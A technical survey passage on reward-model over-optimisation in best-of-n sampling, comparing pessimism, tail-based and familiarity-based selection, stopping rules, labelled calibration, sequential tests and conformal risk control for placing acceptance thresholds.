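Pessimism gives slightly more protection than a threshold against squared error and less against rare harm. Its larger theoretical advantage appears only with a small ε and a good policy that relies on some very rare answers. To get that advantage, a developer has to choose β using ε and C, which are normally unknown. Still, tuning can make pessimism optimal, whereas no choice of n can do this for best-of-n in general.

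The experiments used GSM8K, the harder MATH problems, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU), with four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The setup also gave pessimism an advantage, because it used the best β for pessimism but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n.

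### Reading the error from the shape of the scores

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to use the scores themselves to decide how cautiously to select an answer for each prompt. They rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and call the upper tail heavy when many answers score close to 1, whereas a heavy tail usually means one that produces scores far above the rest. They argue that selection should be aggressive when the tail is light, because good answers are rare, and restrained when it is heavy, because the distortion from selecting harder then outweighs the gain.

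The program draws N answers and estimates a tail index, κ, from about the top √N scores. It then calculates

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a reference value, usually the median κ across prompts. Finally, it returns one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) × R/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

Here λ is a fixed setting that controls the strength of selection. When α is close to 1, the weights are exponential, as in soft best-of-n. When α is 2, they increase linearly with the score.

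The two worlds at the start of this section have the same scores, so they also have the same κ and α. The method is therefore equally cautious in both, although selection helps in one and hurts in the other. The tail index could still be useful if heavy tails tended to accompany unreliable scores in practice, but someone would have to check this against U. The paper's theoretical bound also contains ε, the same squared error as before.

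The formula limits selection pressure, though the paper does not emphasise this. When scores are evenly spread, selection is no stronger than best-of-2 at α = 2, or best-of-3 at α = 1.5, even if λ is close to zero and however many answers the program draws. This limit may partly explain the formula's resistance to over-optimisation.

This limit comes from an apparent mistake in the derivation. The exact solution subtracts a normalising constant from R inside the brackets, as InferenceTimePessimism does with λ, but the printed formula moves it outside. The paper also gives the weights for inference-time pessimism as R/λ, with no threshold, so λ cancels out. If the experiments used that formula, their pessimistic baseline was much weaker than the original algorithm.

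Hsu and colleagues tested N up to 1,024 on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with three language models and four reward models. As N grew, the accuracy of ordinary and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell. The pessimistic baseline levelled off early, and Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than that baseline without the later decline. Results were similar in a test on general instructions, which used another reward model in place of true reward. They warn that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and that their formula for α is a heuristic that can go wrong when the score distribution has several peaks.

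### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses information beyond the scores. Its method, called caution, assumes that a reward model makes its worst errors on answers unlike its usual inputs. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base policy. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unusual, so the program subtracts a multiple of the error from the proxy reward and returns the answer with the highest corrected score.

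The test used Llama 3.2 3B and a reward model called OASST, with the predictor trained only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, and then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Proxy reward and caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

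Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the two less familiar sets of problems, the program got its best results by choosing the most familiar-looking answer without using the proxy reward. This suggests that the reward model made its choices worse overall on those problems.

Some of the correction's benefit may come from lowering the rank of answers in the wrong format. In one example, a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line ranked first of 1,000 by proxy reward and 996th after the correction. The larger networks predicted the features better but led to worse selections, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

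The paper criticises the distribution-based approach of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* as too conservative, because it penalises all unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Caution can be less conservative, but it has no comparable guarantee. Its theorem covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards, where its advantage over best-of-n grows like √(log n). It does not protect against wrong answers that look familiar and score well. It also still picks the top of n answers, so its density ratio can approach n and its worst case for rare harm is the same as that of best-of-n.

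A program could instead apply a percentile threshold to the corrected score. The limit of h/a would then hold even if the correction were useless, because that limit does not depend on what the score measures.

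## What evidence about the error lets the threshold be placed well?

Labels on accepted answers are the most useful evidence for placing a threshold. About 30 are often enough to tell a good proxy from a bad one, and 300 are enough to measure precision to within about five percentage points. Methods without labels rely on an assumption about how right and wrong answers score, and the scores alone cannot confirm it. Labels can become misleading if the prompts, base policy or reward model change.

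### Estimating the turning point from the scores

The option that takes the least work is to assume a distribution for the scores and calculate where over-optimisation begins. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada do this for tasks with checkable answers in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If a fraction p of the base policy's answers are right, n draws contain about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the top score among the right answers is higher than the top score among the wrong ones.

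For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the top score among m answers is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). Only the second term grows with m, so the difference in means matters most at small n and the difference in spread at large n. This gives four patterns, or phases.

| Scores of right answers, compared with wrong ones | Accuracy from n = 1 to n = 2 | Accuracy as n grows without limit |
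|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | Rises | Approaches 100% |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Falls | Approaches 100% |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Rises | Approaches 0 |
| Lower mean, narrower spread | Falls | Approaches 0 |

The third row is over-optimisation. Yano and colleagues estimate the turnover, the n at which the top wrong score catches up with the top right score, as

n* = exp[ (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ].

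This formula is very sensitive to the spreads. With a mean gap of 1, a spread gap of 0.5 puts the turnover at about 7 draws, and a spread gap of 0.25 puts it near 3,000. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. Even with 500 labelled answers of each kind, the estimated spread gap has a standard error of 0.05. An estimate one standard error too high (0.3) would put the turnover at about 260 draws, and an estimate one standard error too low (0.2) would put it at about 270,000.

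The turnover also differs from the best n, as the paper acknowledges. The next table compares the two for a model that is right half the time, with a mean gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers.

| Spread gap | Turnover formula | Best n | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at the turnover | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 64% | 64% | 3 draws on average, 67% accurate |
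| 0.25 | 2,981 | about 30 | 74% | 63% | 17 draws on average, 75% accurate |

In the second row, accuracy falls for thousands of draws before the formula gives a warning. The best threshold moves only from 3 draws to 17, so it is less sensitive than the formula implies.

### Stopping without labels

A program that has only scores does not know which answers are right. Yano and colleagues therefore use the following rule.

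1. Draw at least 32 answers.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the group with the higher mean as the right answers.
3. Stop if the low-scoring group has the wider spread and the estimated turnover is no larger than the number of draws so far.
4. Otherwise draw again, up to a fixed limit.
5. Return the answer with the highest score.

The minimum is 32 draws because the approximation is unreliable with fewer. In the first row of the table above, 32 draws is already too many, because accuracy drops from 64% at n = 5 to 56% at n = 32.

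The wrong answers may have the higher mean score. If their scores are also more widely spread, the rule never stops early and behaves like ordinary best-of-n, whose accuracy in this case falls from the first extra draw. If their scores are less widely spread, the rule can stop just when further draws would have helped.

The team checked how common these cases are on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. Right answers had the higher mean score on 89% of pairs. On 71% of pairs they also had the narrower spread, the pattern the rule is meant to detect. The harmful case, in which wrong answers have a higher mean and a narrower spread, made up 1.4%. Requiring a mean gap of at least 1 cuts this to 0.4% and still covers 57% of pairs.

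These percentages come from labelled answers, and a fit to unlabelled scores may not find the same two groups. With most of the reward models, both right and wrong answers to GSM8K problems had a long tail of low scores. Fitting two normal distributions to a single group of this shape tends to give a narrow high-scoring component and a broad low-scoring one, a pattern that permits stopping even if every answer is right. The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also poor. With one Skywork reward model, it passed a goodness-of-fit test on 41% of problems for right answers and 9% for wrong answers.

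The results below are for a limit of 8,192 draws. The middle columns cover the pairs on which best-of-n eventually over-optimises.

| Reward model | All pairs: best-of-n → early stopping | Over-optimised pairs: best-of-32 | Over-optimised pairs: best-of-n → early stopping | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% → 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% → 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% → 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% → 11.6% | 32% |

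Early stopping recovered between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to over-optimisation. Always stopping at 32 samples would have recovered all of it but lowered accuracy over all pairs to 33.5% and 31.5%.

The paper also measures true reward for the adaptive rule of Kalayci and colleagues, whose own experiments did not. That rule learns the score distribution, but with a target acceptance rate of 0.9 its accuracy still fell slightly, from 32.4% to 32.1%, as the average number of draws rose from 128 to 1,024. The label-free rule's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 33.9% over the same range.

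### Choosing a threshold from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, replaces assumptions about right and wrong answers with measurements. A developer collects a pilot sample, typically 8 to 64 answers per task, each with a correctness label and a verifier score. From this sample, SPLIT estimates how hard the tasks are and how often the verifier passes right and wrong answers. Because a few answers per task are noisy evidence, it pulls each task's estimates towards the overall pattern.

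For a pass/fail rule, it then uses the precision ceiling described earlier, multiplied by the chance that at least one answer passes. To predict best-of-n, it sorts scores into bins. If R_b is the share of answers in bin b or below, the top score falls in bin b with probability R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n. Accuracy is therefore

the sum over bins of (R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n) × (precision in bin b).

SPLIT predicts the success of every option within the budget and chooses the option with the highest predicted success. The options include different models, numbers of answers, numbers of verifier calls and thresholds.

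In one experiment, SPLIT chose a threshold for an AI agent that repairs faults in real software. The experiment used 492 faults from SWE-bench Verified, with 22 attempted repairs of each, and the verifier was a language model that estimated the chance that a repair was correct. If no attempt passed the threshold, nothing was submitted and the run counted as a failure. With one attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt to use instead. SPLIT chose no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

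| Method | Average shortfall from the best threshold (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SPLIT, verifier error rates vary by task | 0.33 |
| SPLIT, same error rates for all tasks | 2.36 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |
| No verifier | 3.58 |

The second version does badly because this verifier is more lenient on easy faults. Combining tasks also overstates how well the verifier selects, because it only selects among repairs for the same fault. It ranked a correct repair above a wrong one 75% of the time within one fault, compared with 79% when the two could come from different faults.

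In every experiment, the best version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. SPLIT only has to rank the options correctly, so an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change its choice. On one set of mathematics problems, its worst forecast was off by 11.1 points on average, but its choices lost only 0.54 points. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker, allowing a loss of about 60 points with 70 calibration tasks.

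SPLIT does worse than simpler methods in some cases. When every model costs the same per token, always using the strongest one is about half a point better than SPLIT. For best-of-n on the software faults, SPLIT's forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple curve fitted to the pilot. SPLIT's forecasts also depend heavily on the highest scores. With the observed tail, it overestimated success at n = 16 by 2.4 points, and with a normal tail it underestimated it by 7.4.

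In the same experiment, returning the top-scoring repair beat every fixed threshold, by 4.4 points at 16 attempts. Some of that gap comes from counting a run as a failure when no repair met the threshold, even though the program could have returned the best repair it rejected.

A pilot can also consist entirely of prompts on which the model nearly always fails, so that almost every pass is a mistake. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses such prompts to raise the threshold as the number of draws grows. To keep the risk of passing any bad answer at 5%, the threshold must be the 95th percentile of bad answers' scores for one draw and about the 99.7th percentile for 16 draws. Raising the threshold limits false passes on these prompts, but it also pushes selection towards the highest scores, where the proxy may be least reliable.

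### Which answers to label

A pilot of randomly chosen answers provides little evidence about a high threshold. If a developer labels 1,000 random answers, only about 10 come from the top 1% of scores. If 7 of those 10 are right, the estimated precision is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Getting 100 labels in the top 1% this way takes about 10,000 labels in total.

If 100 of 10,000 answers pass the threshold τ, the developer must generate and score all 10,000 but needs to label only those 100. This is a fraction a of the labels needed to cover every answer, where a is the acceptance probability. The labels also show the precision at every higher threshold, since the developer can discard the answers that would no longer pass. To find out whether a lower threshold would be better, the developer also needs labels for answers that score just below τ, because the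 best threshold is where the average true reward at the threshold equals the average above it.

The labelled sample should contain one accepted answer per prompt. Labelling every passing answer in a large pool would give too much weight to easy prompts, because many of their answers pass. The answers a threshold rule delivers to users already form such a sample.

When some answers are more likely to be labelled than others, the analysis has to correct for this by giving more weight to the less likely ones, so a labelled answer that had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen counts ten times. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use this correction and send people the items whose labels are hardest to predict. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model answers, their method needed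 about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within about five points either way, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. The method assumes that items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

Concentrating labels on uncertain items can slow a test down. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies how to check whether a model update is an improvement, and shows that the usual formula rarely labels items on which an automatic judge is confident. A confident mistake would then carry an enormous weight, so the test has to stay cautious and takes longer. As the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, this formula needed more labels. The paper's own method labels each item with a probability at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. This matters for thresholds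 because accepted answers are the ones the scorer rates highest.

### Testing a threshold with about 30 labels

A developer can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to check a threshold while the system is in use. Suppose the developer considers a precision of 0.8 among accepted answers good and 0.6 bad, and accepts a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. The test keeps a running total that starts at 0.

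1. Label a new accepted answer.
2. If it is right, add ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. If it is wrong, add ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69.
3. Keep the threshold if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and abandon it if the total reaches −2.94.
4. Otherwise, label another answer.

If the precision is 0.8, each label adds 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.092 on average. The total ends at 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65 on average, so the test takes about 2.65 / 0.092 = 29 labels. If the precision is 0.6, the test takes about 25 labels. A test with a fixed sample size would need about 54 labels for the same error rates. The test can stop after as few as 11 labels if all the answers are right, or 5 if all are wrong.

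The test needs more labels when the two precisions are closer together. Telling a precision of 0.9 from 0.8 takes about 72 labels if the proxy is good and 60 if it is bad. Telling 0.95 from 0.9 takes about 159 labels if the proxy is good and 128 if it is bad. If the true precision is 0.7, halfway between the original two values, the test takes about 43 labels and is about equally likely to come out either way.

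### Tests that allow the plan to change

Wald's guarantee requires the developer to fix both hypotheses, and therefore τ, in advance. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, ran into this limitation when they used the test to decide whether the leading answer to a prompt was the one the model gives most of the time. Whenever a different answer took the lead, the hypothesis changed and the guarantee no longer applied. The same would happen if a developer raised τ after a few bad labels and carried on with the same total. (They also list checking after every label as a problem, but Wald designed his test for that.)

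Repeating an ordinary fixed-sample test as labels arrive can raise its error rate well above the nominal level. In a simulation in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), standard methods for ranking models had a nominal error rate of 5% but made errors in 30% to 51% of runs when the results were checked 200 times. An anytime-valid test, which keeps its error rate at or below the nominal level however often the results are checked, made errors in 1.6% of runs.

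Anytime-valid tests work like bets against the claim that the proxy is bad. To test whether precision exceeds 0.6, the tester starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 4/3 after each right answer and by 1/2 after each wrong one. If the true precision is 0.6, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower precision, it loses on average. By Ville's inequality, if the precision is 0.6 or lower, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

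If the true precision is 0.8, the wealth reaches 20 after about 33 labels, slightly more than Wald's test needs. If it is 0.7, these bets lose slowly and the wealth may never reach 20. The best bets for 0.7 would take about 139 labels. The developer can use earlier labels to adjust the size of each bet, as long as the bet is set before the next label is seen.

Such a test can also cover several thresholds at once. Singh and Chowdhury run a separate bet for each answer the model gives and divide the permitted error among the bets in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. A developer could do the same for thresholds. With a total error of 5%, the bet on the first threshold would have to reach a wealth of 40, which takes about 40 labels at a precision of 0.8. The bet on the second would have to reach 120, which takes about 52 labels at the same precision.

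Singh and Chowdhury's method uses no correctness labels, and its guarantee covers only the claim that the model gives an answer more than half the time. They point out that a confidently mistaken model quickly gets a certificate for a wrong answer. In their experiments, 94.5% of the answers certified before the budget ran out were correct, so assuming that the majority answer is right worked well on those benchmarks.

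### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) presents a method that sets a threshold once, from n labelled calibration prompts. Let the loss be 1 if the program returns a wrong answer, and 0 if it returns a right answer or none. To keep the expected loss at or below α, the developer chooses the lowest τ for which

total loss on the calibration prompts ≤ α × (n + 1) − 1.

With 99 calibration prompts and a limit of 5%, the threshold can allow at most four wrong answers. With fewer than 19 prompts, no threshold qualifies. The method doesn't assume anything about how the scores are distributed, but it requires the new prompt to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, which means that any order of them is equally likely. It also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold τ rises.

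The second requirement holds if the program makes one draw per prompt and refuses if that draw fails, because raising τ can only turn a wrong answer into a refusal. But the guarantee may then mean little, since a threshold that accepts 4% of answers, all of them wrong, has a loss of only 4%. If the program instead keeps drawing until an answer passes, raising τ can raise the loss, as happens in over-optimisation. Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the original method "can fail arbitrarily badly" in such cases.

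*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each prompt's loss at τ with its largest loss at τ or any stricter threshold. This keeps the guarantee but can be very pessimistic. Applying the same correction to the average loss is less pessimistic, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of many calibration prompts.

Angelopoulos instead gives a guarantee for precision itself, for a system that makes one scored prediction per prompt. With n calibration examples and a target error rate of α, precision is at least

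1 − α − 2 × max{α, 1 − α} × E[K] / (n + 1).

K is the largest number of places the chosen threshold moves in the ranking of scores when one example is left out. With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the guaranteed precision is 89.1% if K averages 5 and 81.0% if it averages 50. K tends to be small when the scores rank answers well. It can be large when the error rate stays just above the target over a wide range of thresholds, so a proxy that ranks answers poorly can weaken the guarantee.

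Conformal guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses Learn-Then-Test, which gives a stronger guarantee. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and accepts the threshold only if the labelled answers are enough to reject that hypothesis. For a single threshold, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong takes at least 59 labelled answers with no mistakes. Choosing freely among 20 thresholds raises this minimum to 117 with the simplest correction for multiple tests.

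Conformal methods suit a developer who needs to choose a threshold using a fixed set of labels, while anytime-valid tests suit one who already has a threshold and can keep collecting labels until it is clear whether that threshold is acceptable.

### When a calibration stops being valid

Precision can change when the prompts change, even if the model and the verifier stay the same. The earlier verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers has a precision of 98% on easy prompts (p = 0.8) and 34% on hard ones (p = 0.05). If 90% of users' prompts are easy and the rest are hard, 91% of returned answers are right. If half are easy, 66% are right.

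A new base policy can change the verifier's error rates. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of two Llama models under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. When the threshold was reset for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9. Resetting the threshold removed the problem for these reward models, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. On a set of programming tasks, the share of wrong programs that passed the tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

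The old τ can't be relied on with a new reward model, because the new model's scores may be on a different scale. A percentile threshold can adapt to the new scale without labels, but the precision above it is unknown until someone measures it again.

Some methods adjust for a known change. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) weights the calibration data by how much more likely each action is under the new policy than under the old one. It then finds the largest density ratio that keeps the risk within the limit. A stopping threshold also caps the density ratio, at 1/a. Weighting cannot help with answers the old policy never gave, because they have no labels.

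To detect unexpected changes, a developer can keep labelling some accepted answers and bet against the claim that precision is still at least 0.8. The bet starts with a wealth of 1, which each right answer multiplies by 3/4 and each wrong answer doubles, and a wealth of 20 raises the alarm. If precision falls to 0.6 at the start, the alarm takes about 29 labels. After 100 labels at a precision of 0.8, however, the wealth is typically down to about 1/9,000, and detecting a fall to 0.6 then takes about 116 more labels. Restarting the bet regularly avoids this delay, but each restart adds a false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

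### Judges that share the proxy's mistakes

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use a language model as a judge. Suppose 60% of the answers a threshold accepts are right, and the judge approves all the right answers and half the wrong ones. The measured precision is then 80%. Using Wald's test, the developer would keep this threshold 95% of the time, even though its true precision is 60%, the value they called bad.

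Adding judges may not help. Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH500 problems. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by only 2.6%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. A developer therefore has to test whether extra judges help on their particular task.

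Judges can still reduce the number of human labels needed. Zhou and colleagues use a judge's predictions to choose which items people label and to make the estimate more precise, and their method's error guarantee holds even if the judge is wrong. But they cite a result showing that when a judge is no better than the model under test, correcting its verdicts with a random sample of human labels can at best halve the number of labels needed.
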